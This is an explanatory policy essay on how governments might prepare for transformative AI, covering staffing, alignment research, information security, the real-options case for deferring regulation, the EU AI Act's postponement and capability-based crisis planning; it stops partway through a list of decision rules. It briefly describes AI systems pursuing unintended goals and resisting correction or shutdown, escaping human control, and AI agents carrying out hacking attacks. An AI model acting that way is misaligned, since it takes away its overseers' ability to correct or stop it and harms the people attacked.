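# How governments can prepare for AI risk: staffing, alignment research, information security and the choice to wait

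## What governments are being asked to prepare for

Artificial intelligence (AI) may become dangerous enough to threaten whole societies, and governments have to decide how to respond before anyone knows whether the danger will arrive, when, or in what form. Governments that do nothing may face a crisis without officials who understand the technology, but early laws may address the wrong danger and can stay in force long after the reasons for them have gone. Some people who expect AI to transform society therefore advise governments to hold off on strong rules for now and prepare by hiring people who understand AI, learning what the systems can do, funding research on making them safe, and helping the companies that build them keep their secrets.

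The forecast behind this advice concerns transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Roughly, it means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because that leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that a technology can meet in any of three ways. AI systems might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a change. They might be able to do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might become advanced enough to drive the change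 by itself. None of this requires human-like consciousness or a full range of human abilities. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, says that most people who come across the short definition misunderstand it. The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally, so a technology that only reshapes a few industries falls well short.

People who worry about transformative AI have three main dangers in mind. The first is loss of control. AI systems could pursue goals that nobody intended, and people could be unable to correct or stop them. The second, more familiar danger is misuse. Someone could use AI to design a biological weapon or attack the computer systems a country depends on. The third is concentration of power. One government, company or small group could use AI to entrench itself so firmly that nobody could remove it.

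An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, and alignment research is work on how to achieve this. Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, or of how it behaves.

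### Karnofsky's reasons for holding back

In the blog post *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) discussed what governments should do about AI. He wrote mainly with the United States in mind, but thought that other governments with geopolitical weight or major AI projects on their territory could matter as much. He expected governments to play crucial roles eventually, but most of the ways they might get involved as of February 2023 made him nervous.

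His first reason was that people knew very little about what the decisive situations would look like, so he preferred actions that would help in many futures and do limited harm if he was wrong.

The second was regulatory stickiness, the tendency of government rules and programmes to persist after they stop making sense. Karnofsky thought companies shed outdated processes much more easily than governments do, though he offered no cases or data to support this. He wanted governments to keep their options open instead of committing early. His concern covered processes and projects as well as regulations. It therefore applies to everything he went on to recommend, since a research programme or a new office can outlive its purpose just as a rule can.

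Third, he feared that governments leaned too far towards what he called the competition frame and were not receptive enough to the caution frame.

Karnofsky also wrote in a footnote that even a very influential person will find it much harder to predict what a government will end up doing than what a company will do, and that any campaign for good AI policy also raises the profile of AI among politicians who may then act badly. This is a reason for outsiders to be careful about lobbying, but it applies less to an official who already has a budget and must spend it on something.

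### The caution frame and the competition frame

Karnofsky explained the two frames at length in an earlier Cold Takes essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*. People who take the caution frame worry most that the world will develop powerful AI too quickly and carelessly. For them, the worst outcome is misaligned AI that pushes humanity aside. The second worst is that rival countries with enormously capable technology race to expand. Those countries might go to war, and one regime could end up permanently in control. It would be better if countries negotiated limits, and best if they coordinated well enough to delay irreversible steps while people work out what future they want. People who take this view therefore want trust between the major powers, less investment in AI research, and more time.

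People who take the competition frame ask who will be in charge when transformative AI arrives. If one country develops it first, its government could make many of the decisions that shape what follows, so it matters a great deal whether that government is authoritarian and whether it understands the risks. People who hold this view tend to favour speeding up AI development in countries or companies that seem likely to use it well.

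The two frames often lead to opposite recommendations. Haste and hostility towards rival states are dangers under the caution frame but often goals under the competition frame. Karnofsky admitted that this division is imperfect, because a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it gains a large enough lead to slow down later.

He took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition, for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Helping the good side win is more inspiring than preventing a disaster caused by sloppy engineering, and people are too confident about which side is good. Speeding up AI is exciting and pays well. Falling behind a rival is also easier to picture than misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction.

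Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, racing raises the chance of the worst outcome, and caution should take priority. If it is easy, advanced AI will probably do what its owner wants, and the main question becomes who owns it. Karnofsky pointed to an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, some put it above 95%, and the rest were spread across the range between. Since all of them had chosen to work on the problem, unfamiliarity with it does not explain their disagreement.

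### What he recommended

The 2023 essay has eight suggestions, and Karnofsky said himself that he did not have many concrete ones to offer.

- Avoid premature action. He included in this any increase in government research on making AI systems more capable.
- Build up personnel and expertise. Governments can educate the staff they have and try to hire people who already think carefully about the largest risks and weigh caution against competition.
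- Keep terrible people out of power, a task in which voters can help.
- Gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries.
- Fund alignment research, ideally on the most crucial problems, through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Together the two spent over $10 billion a year.
- Keep options open for monitoring and regulating AI later.
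- Build relationships with leading AI researchers and organizations, so that officials can handle a future crisis more smoothly.
- Encourage investment in information security, which means protecting model weights, research secrets and computer systems from theft, tampering and unauthorized use. Karnofsky thought governments were often better than companies at keeping out determined, well-funded attackers.

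He ranked intelligence on foreign AI above the other practical steps because it would be useful whatever it showed. A government needs to know if another country is close to deploying a dangerous system, and knowing that no country is could prevent what he called "premature and paranoid racing". However, the benefit depends on who reads the intelligence. Officials already committed to viewing AI as a competition between countries could take an ambiguous report about a rival's progress as grounds to speed up, which is one reason to build expertise before collecting intelligence, or at least at the same time.

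Information security appeals both to people who want their own country to lead in AI and to people who want every country to slow down. The first group does not want a rival to copy their country's best models, and the second does not want a theft to add another competitor to the race. Alignment research also appeals to both groups, at least in theory, since a country gains little from being first with a system it cannot control. The advice against government research on capabilities lacks this shared appeal, because people who see AI as a competition between countries would recommend that research.

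The list has little of the detail a work plan needs. The essay includes no sums of money apart from the two agencies' total budgets, no deadlines, and no way to tell whether a government has done what it was asked. For example, it does not specify how much of that $10 billion should go to alignment research or how many knowledgeable officials would be enough.

### How far AI had moved by the end of 2026

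In the earlier essay, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He did not expect a crisis within months, and on those odds there seems to be time for a few years of preparation.

By autumn 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of the work of building their successors. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks that year studying Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The figures in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* show that the models' scores on standard tests have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remained in control of the process, but METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. The finding has weaknesses, which Lorica (2026)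 describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and draws largely on tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Models did less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Even so, in an interview quoted by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a one in three chance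 that the current path would lead within a year to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. By then AI agents had carried out several hacking attacks, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace.

A government that has only begun to hire has very little time to prepare if Christiano is even roughly right, but it may have years if Hong's results are the better guide. The evidence as of late 2026 does not settle which, though it makes Karnofsky's long horizon a much riskier basis for planning than it was when he wrote.

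### Preparatory steps and stronger measures

Most of Karnofsky's recommendations are preparatory steps, meaning government actions that improve later decisions or responses while restricting AI development little or not at all now. Stronger measures are binding limits on developing or releasing AI, such as licensing, mandatory safety standards, caps or a halt. Winter and Bullock's 2026 proposal, radical optionality, builds on the same distinction. Governments would spend heavily on the capacity to regulate but avoid overregulating for now.

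*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares several stronger measures that were before Congress in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a licence. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards, let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and allow officials to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards but would still let the government block dangerous models. California was considering its own measures. Hashim and colleagues note that a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for state powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which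 AI systems develop more powerful successors by themselves.

Stronger measures also need preparation. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, which requires staff who know how to test them. Most of the bill's provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, so a government that waited until passage to start hiring would have to recruit those staff within that time.

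A measure is preparatory if companies may still train and release the same models after it takes effect, even if compliance is compulsory and costs money. Two kinds of rule are hard to classify by this test.

One preparatory step is mandatory reporting, a law that could require companies to tell the government about serious incidents, evaluation results or the start of large training runs. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* includes mandatory incident reporting to Congress among the ideas that might win large majorities in both parties. Reporting takes staff time and may embarrass a company, but it does not stop the company from doing anything, and it gives officials information they would need for later decisions. This holds as long as the company can carry on after sending its report, because a company that has to wait for an official's approval is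 in practice applying for a licence. Reporting rules can also be hard to change, so a form designed around one generation of models may collect the wrong information about the next.

Mandatory security standards are harder to classify. Karnofsky's list leaves room for them, since he wrote that governments could help with strong security at key AI companies "and even enforce" it. Free advice from a government's security experts restricts nobody. A legal duty to protect model weights, backed by fines, adds costs and may slow researchers down, but the company can keep training models while it pays. The proposal from 80,000 Hours is stricter. In response to the possible theft of American model weights by the Chinese government, Congress could require companies to fix the problem before they continue training more powerful models. A company that could not meet the standard would have to stop,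 possibly for years, because nobody knows how long it would take to build adequate protection against a capable state.

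## The case for deferring stronger measures

An investor who owns land but does not know whether a factory there would be profitable can build now or wait until demand is clearer. Economists call the chance to wait a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to act later. It has value because the investor may learn that the factory would have failed. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applied this idea to AI bills for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks legislators, who usually ask whether to pass a rule, should ask whether to pass it now or keep the power to pass it later, a framing he borrows from the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan.

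A bill that would do slightly more good than harm can still be a mistake, because by passing it the government gives up the chance to learn more first. Rinehart argues that the gap between fast technology and slow law, known as the pacing problem, is often a reason to wait, because rules written for a fast-changing technology are more likely to be wrong. Many people see the same gap as a reason to hurry.

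He does not think this leaves the public unprotected. He points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recall powers and case law on algorithmic discrimination. He admits that waiting leaves companies unsure what rules they will eventually face, but he thinks a badly designed state law would be worse.

### What has to be true for waiting to pay

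Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something in the meantime. Some of what it needs to know will come out anyway as people use AI systems and things go wrong. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that lawsuits bring out facts that nobody drafting a law in advance could foresee. But a lawsuit usually follows an injury, and officials also need tests or reports to learn about models that are still inside the companies that built them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a rule proposed under President Biden that would have made developers of the most advanced systems report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. The paper estimates that this would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive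 order behind it, and so lost an easy way to learn what it needs to know while it waits.

The case for waiting also depends on stronger measures still being possible later. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which problems people can safely leave until much more capable AI is available to help, and find several opportunities that close early. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate. Leaders serve terms of several years, so those in charge during a crisis may have been chosen before it begins. Rival countries may agree to share power only while neither knows which will come out ahead. A government also can't decide who may use a model once a foreign state has copied its weights. If AI is moving as fast as Christiano thinks possible, the chance to act may pass before the government has learned much.

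Finally, detecting a danger helps only if the government can respond to it. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but a government that detects a danger may still lack the legal power to intervene or the staff to do it well, and hiring technical staff is slow.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much depends on these conditions. All its numbers are invented.

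Suppose the risk from AI will turn out to be either serious or mild, and nobody yet knows which. A strict rule passed now is worth +60 if the risk is serious, because it prevents much of the harm, and −40 if the risk is mild, because it blocks useful products and is hard to repeal. The government could instead wait until it knows which is true. If the risk is serious, acting then is worth +40 if the government has already built the capacity to respond, but only +5 if it hasn't. Building that capacity subtracts 3, which is all that a government that prepared and waited loses if the risk is mild.

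| Policy | Risk serious | Risk mild | Average value at a 30% chance of serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | +60 | −40 | −10 |
| Wait without preparing | +5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Prepare, then wait | +37 | −3 | 9 |

Weighting each outcome by its chance gives an average of 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10 for the strict rule and 0.3 × 40 − 3 = 9 for preparing and waiting.

If *p* is the chance that the risk is serious, the strict rule is worth 100*p* − 40 and preparing is worth 40*p* − 3. The two are equal when 60*p* = 37, so acting now is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 62%. If the only alternative were never acting, the government should pass the strict rule at any chance above 40%. Nearly all of the increase from 40% to 62% comes from preparation, because a government that would wait unprepared should pass the strict rule at any chance above about 42%. On these numbers, the real-options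 argument gives little support for waiting without preparing.

The result also changes if one of the conditions fails. If the danger grows during the delay, so that a prepared response is worth only 20, acting now is better once the chance reaches about 46%. If waiting brings no information, the government faces the same 30% chance later, still has no good reason to pass the rule, and has lost 3 without any benefit. The result also assumes that a bad rule is hard to remove. If the government could repeal it quickly, so that a mistake lost 10 instead of 40, passing the rule at once would be worth 11 at a 30% chance, compared with 9 for preparing.

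Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real AI policy. But the example shows that two people can agree on how likely AI is to pose a serious risk and still disagree about whether to defer stronger measures, because one thinks delay would do more harm or that bad laws are easier to fix.

### How hard rules are to undo

Dickinson and Frazier give a plausible explanation of why regulations are hard to undo. Once a law is in force, companies reorganize around it and other businesses grow up to help them comply, so both have reasons to keep it. A large market can also spread its rules to places that never voted for them. Their example is a California flammability rule for furniture fabric that in effect became the national standard. Flame retardants that may be toxic became common in homes, and people understood the harm to health only later. This is the most worrying case that critics of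 early regulation cite, because the rule both spread and did harm. But it is a single case, and they do not compare it with rules that governments corrected quickly or harms that grew while governments waited.

Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which the US government tried to prevent problems from home taping. By their account, the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, while the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better. The case suggests that legislators are bad at predicting technology, but it is weak evidence that early rules do lasting damage. A law can remain in force for decades and do very little harm if the technology has moved beyond its scope, and Winter and Bullock do not describe any harm from this one. In the worked example, such a rule would produce neither the gain of 60 nor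 the loss of 40.

California's SB 1047, a bill on AI itself, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock think this threshold would have been out of date within months. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, then among the most capable reasoning models, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cost of a final run leaves out earlier experiments. The bill would also have covered models above the threshold, so it would still have been of some use despite the gap, which was perhaps a serious one. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill, and because of the veto, nobody can know how long California would have taken to pass one.

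A limit based on cost can miss capable models that are cheap to train, but Dickinson and Frazier expect limits based on computation to end up covering ordinary ones. They criticize SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act for using training computation as a measure of danger, because many more models than legislators intended will soon pass the limit.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update the definition. They accept that this gives unelected officials more power. They think legislators probably added the cost limit to SB 1047 to reassure start-ups that the bill would apply only to very large businesses. Dickinson and Frazier suggest writing laws that are easier to get rid of. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition is met, such as the agency in charge having staff who can enforce it. Dickinson and Frazier would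 also have the law require a later review of whether it worked.

If such clauses worked reliably, they would weaken the case for waiting, since a mistake would do less harm. The two scholars doubt that American legislators will use them, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act is a better test than SB 1047 of how hard AI laws are to change, because the EU passed it and then had to decide whether to amend it. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, and many of them were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing them, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Shumaker's *Council Gives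 Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, dates the political agreement to 7 May 2026, Parliament's approval to 16 June, and approval by the Council, which represents the member governments, to 29 June. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

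The EU changed the AI Act fairly quickly, taking just over eight months to postpone some of the best-known duties in this major law. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a product counts as high-risk, and moved most AI in machinery under that industry's own rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures to support that understanding. The EU also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

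Vera Lúcia Raposo is much more critical in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act's real difficulties lie in its design, which the EU left mostly unchanged. The technical standards, which are supposed to suit fields as different as healthcare and law enforcement, are still unfinished. Too few organizations are qualified to assess products under all the laws that apply to them. The Act still presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although few developers can confidently say whether a model exceeds that threshold. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2025) had already called the threshold outdated when the Commission made its proposal.

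Raposo's description of the changes as "more cosmetic than real" undersells the new definition and the treatment of machinery, and she herself praises the ban on non-consensual images. Her complaint about the computing limit is stronger. Winter and Bullock say the Act leaves the definition of systemic-risk models largely to a regulator, the European AI Office, so the limit was one of the easier parts to update. Officials may think the limit is right, but if it is outdated, giving an agency the power to revise a rule does not guarantee that the agency will do so.

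The reasons for the delay have more to do with preparation than with stickiness. The European Union blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the authorities mattered more. The standards are voluntary, and companies can show that they comply without them, but the law cannot work unless somebody in each country enforces it. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, calls the postponement inevitable because the original date was practically impossible to meet. The EU passed the rules first and tried to build the capacity to apply them afterwards, which is the mistake a sunrise clause is supposed to prevent.

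Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, said the postponement was "not about backing down from the rules". Opponents did not believe her. The European consumer organization BEUC told Euronews that the plan was deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of large technology companies. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* says the EU rolled back safeguards before they had begun to apply, when it could have supplied guidance, money and enforcement instead. If this is right, supporters of early rules have a problem besides stickiness, because a law passed before anyone can enforce it may be weakened before it protects anybody.

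On balance, the episode is evidence against the strong version of stickiness, in which a rule becomes nearly impossible to change once it has passed. It is weaker evidence about rules that have been in force for years, because the postponed duties had not yet begun and the interests that Dickinson and Frazier expect to form around a law had little time to develop. The postponed duties are also only loosely related to transformative AI. The more relevant parts of the Act stayed in place, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The new dates for the high-risk duties apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or pass another amendment.

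### Radical optionality

Rinehart mostly explains why legislators should not pass bills yet. Winter and Bullock are more interested in what governments should do while they wait. Their proposal, radical optionality, rests on four assumptions.

- There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should best handle them.
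- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building institutions that can provide the oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

They leave the argument for the first assumption to other writers. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the case published that July, asks readers to grant only "some possibility" within about 15 years. The fourth assumption matters most for the conclusion. If a government could assemble a competent regulator in a few weeks, it would lose little by waiting unprepared, and the 5 in the worked example would rise towards 40. The EU's experience supports this assumption, since some member states still had no national authorities almost two years after the Act came into force.

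Winter and Bullock want AI companies to publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to the government in confidence. Independent or government auditors would check whether the companies follow these policies. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, more government testing of models, better security at AI companies and much better pay for technical staff. All of these measures, including the compulsory ones, count as preparatory steps.

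The real-options argument for waiting also counts against some kinds of deregulation, because a legislature can lose options by promising not to regulate as well as by regulating too early. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023) and would have been unlikely either to reverse it or to replace the state laws with federal ones.

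Winter and Bullock also argue that people who want strict rules at once should still support the preparatory steps, because these are politically realistic, whereas in April 2026 an international ban on developing the most advanced AI or a halt to building data centres had no real chance of becoming law soon. By December the contrast was weaker, because Congress had bills before it that would let the government block the release of dangerous models. None had passed, and the preparatory steps would help enforce any of them, so the advice still makes sense. But what legislators would consider had changed a good deal in eight months, so political realism is a weak reason to stop asking for stronger measures.

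### Whether a 95% chance of waste is acceptable

The approach is "radical" in that Winter and Bullock would have governments set almost no limit on the money, staff time and political effort they devote to keeping their options open. They write that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the 5% chance of some good effect would justify it a thousand times over, because so much depends on how the arrival of transformative AI goes.

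Some invented figures help to test this. Take a measure that costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of working. It breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. For the measure to return a thousand times its cost on average, success would have to be worth $2 trillion. Suppose avoiding an AI catastrophe is worth $100 trillion. The measure then breaks even if success lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 50,000, which seems achievable for a good research programme or testing agency. The thousandfold return requires success to lower the chance by two percentage points, which very few single measures could manage. If success lowered the chance by only one in a million, the expected benefit would be $5 million, a twentieth of the cost.

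The claim is a reasonable defence of taking chances on preparation, but "some positive impact" is not enough to support it. The size of the effect matters as much as the chance of success, and Winter and Bullock do not estimate that size for any of their proposals.

Without limits, the argument would also justify almost any measure, including an immediate halt to AI development, because if the stakes are high enough, even a tiny chance of helping is enough. Earlier in their essay, Winter and Bullock respond to a version of this argument, in which some scholars use the possibility of human extinction to defend very strict precautions. They reply that restrictions in democracies may not reduce the danger, since authoritarian states would keep developing AI, and that AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. A measure's possible harms therefore have to be weighed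 against its possible benefits, and this applies to spending too. A measure with a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm has no expected net benefit, however high the stakes.

Winter and Bullock say governments should avoid counterproductive measures, take harm to innovation seriously, and decline to recommend wider emergency powers. Their argument covers only measures that cost money and are unlikely to do damage, so it does not justify a halt or a licensing system. It also doesn't help an official choose between two such measures, which matters because qualified people and ministers' attention are scarce even if money is plentiful, and a poor programme can use up both. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their policies would become redundant if AI progress levelled off, but if Karnofsky is right about stickiness, many of the new offices would carry on anyway.

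### Whether capacity invites its own use

A government that has spent years preparing to regulate AI may become too eager to do it. Winter and Bullock call this worry legitimate and cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. They answer that most of what they recommend is hard to abuse. An agency does not gain the power to ban anything by receiving reports, testing models and employing good engineers. For the rest, they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

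The first part of this reply is fairly convincing, though expertise does make regulation easier. Officials who have collected reports for three years will find it simpler to draft a strict rule, and a minister who wants one will have experts to consult. The second part is weaker. In the United States, the supervision would come from Congress and the White House, but White House oversight is little protection if the executive branch is misusing its own powers. In the essay's own example of abuse, as Winter and Bullock see it, the Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation.

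Bullock adds that companies might be better off with a capable regulator. If AI advances quickly and the public suddenly demands action, the government will probably act whether or not it is ready, and an unprepared government is more likely to write crude rules.

Suppose, in the worked example, that building capacity creates some chance that the government passes the strict rule straight away, at a 30% chance of serious risk, when it should have waited. That mistake is worth −13, which is the −10 from the rule and the 3 already spent. Preparing is still better than waiting unprepared as long as the chance of the mistake is below about one in three. Someone who thinks that officials with the means to regulate nearly always do so too soon will put the chance above that threshold and judge preparation to be the worse choice. The threshold also assumes that an unprepared government never acts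 too soon, which favors the objection if Bullock is right about public pressure.

### Waiting for certainty, and relying on existing law

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with people who would put off even preparation until the danger is clearer. They think AI will more likely than not set off a period of extremely rapid technological change this century, perhaps starting within a decade, though they admit that progress could slow. They argue that much of the useful preparation costs little if nothing happens, and that certainty may come too late to prepare. They compare preparing to buying home insurance, which nobody can do once there is smoke in the house.

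This is a good answer to people who want proof before hiring anyone, but it does not settle when to pass strict rules. Evidence may come too late for those as well, as advocates of acting now point out. The difference is the loss from being wrong, which in the worked example is 3 for preparation and 40 for a strict rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse are themselves open to measures well beyond preparation. Their list of ways to slow the most rapid changes includes compulsory testing before release, with conditions a model must meet, although they think such rules would probably need international agreement.

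The free-market view is that governments need little of this preparation. Winter and Bullock associate it with the writer Adam Thierer, who they say favours "permissionless innovation", in which government enforces existing laws and helps industry agree on voluntary standards. They take the historical case for this view seriously, suggesting that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have avoided. But they point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without restriction. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission did, some regulation will follow, whatever people think of markets in general. They suspect that people who want no new rules usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become that powerful.

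If so, much of the disagreement is about how likely serious risk is. In the worked example, preparation is worth its cost only if the chance of serious risk is above about 9%, so someone who puts it at 2% is right to save the money.

The other possibility is that existing law can provide most of the protection that preparing would. Dickinson and Frazier make this case in more detail than Rinehart. Judges already know how to decide whether a product was defective, a warning inadequate or an operator careless, and they can apply the same principles to AI without a statute written around today's technology. If courts and existing agencies could achieve 30 of the 40 points that a prepared government achieves, preparing would be no better than waiting at a 30% chance of serious risk.

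This seems plausible for a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian or a chatbot that defames someone, because there is a victim, a defendant who can pay, and time to learn from the case before the next one. It seems less plausible for the dangers that worry Karnofsky. A company may be unable to pay for the damage from an epidemic caused with the help of its model, and nobody could sue an AI system that had escaped human control. Winter and Bullock consider liability a valuable incentive but doubt that current law makes companies as careful as they should be. They also note that schemes for private regulators, such as those proposed by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, still need a competent public office to license the regulators and remove bad ones.

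Dickinson and Frazier would also allow legislation if AI creates truly new risks to whole systems. They would have legislators write narrow, temporary laws for those risks while the courts handle the rest, and they want legislators to develop expertise before imposing duties. Legislators would have to acquire that expertise before an emergency, so even this version of waiting includes some of the preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend.

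## Choosing which steps come first and how much to spend

A government that decides to prepare for AI risk has to choose where to begin, because even with plenty of money it has few people who can run the programmes. It can rank the dangers and start with those that are both likely and very harmful. Or it can imagine many different crises, work out what it would need to do in each, and start with the abilities that would help in most of them.

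### Ranking risks by likelihood and harm

Many governments keep a risk register, a list of possible disasters ordered by how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. A flood that has a 10% chance of happening in a given year and would cost £1 billion has an expected harm of £100 million a year. So does a chemical accident that has a 1% chance and would cost £10 billion. The method suits floods because there are long records of them.

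Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that ranking risks by likelihood works poorly for AI, because experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the country's public risk register, also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in a year. A crisis that officials expected in four years would be left out, even though hiring and training people to handle it could take much of that time. The register treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other dangers worse, so it has no separate entry for a sudden AI emergency.

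A government can rank roughly the right danger first and still prepare badly for it. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people could pass on without feeling ill. Mengesha and colleagues write that the UK's preparations had not anticipated this, and that the response was ineffective as a result. The mistake was to prepare for one particular kind of pandemic. A plan that relies on sick people staying at home fails when people without symptoms spread the disease, whereas the ability to test many people quickly would help against either virus. An official review later recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how they affect one another.

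Likelihood still matters, because a government that ignored it would have no reason to prepare for an epidemic before an asteroid strike. But even a good ranking of dangers is only the start of a plan, and with AI the ranking is mostly guesswork.

### From scenarios to capabilities

American defence and homeland-security planners have long used the alternative, capability-based planning. The UK has its own version, and its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 national response capabilities. Neither country has a set of AI scenarios to go with these exercises. Mengesha and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce propose a way to build one.

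The team begins with four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they choose three features that each have two possible values. For loss of control, advanced AI may be held by few actors or many, the harm may be tangible or intangible, and AI systems may or may not have begun improving themselves. This gives eight combinations per class, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each one, choosing the most severe if several fit. They want variety, so they do not try to pick the most likely scenarios. As a warning, they cite the 15 scenarios behind the US government's list of emergency capabilities. Twelve were about terrorism, which tilted the list towards terrorism. Choosing the features in advance lets readers see where this kind of bias comes from, but does not remove it.

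Next, the team describes each government capability as a function and a target. For example, "contain" and "deployment" together mean that a government can cut off an AI model already in use. The full list has 65 pairs. Raters then answer three yes/no questions, or gates, about each capability for every scenario.

- Is it applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could put it to use in time without having prepared for this?
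- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and nothing else could take its place?

A capability that is applicable but not deployable has to exist before the crisis starts, so it is a candidate for work now. The raters also score how effective the capability would be, from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis). They score how much harm its use would do to others, from 1 (it takes only money and effort) to 3 (damage that lasts for years or falls on people who had little to gain). They write down their reasons before scoring. They also fix the moment in the scenario when the government would first need the capability, know that it should use it, and be able to use it. Without that convention, one rater might judge a shutdown order issued on the first day of a crisis and another might judge one issued in the third week.

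Finally, the government chooses a decision rule and scores each capability by the share of scenarios in which the capability satisfies that rule. The pilot compares five decision rules.

- No-regret: effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of at most 2.
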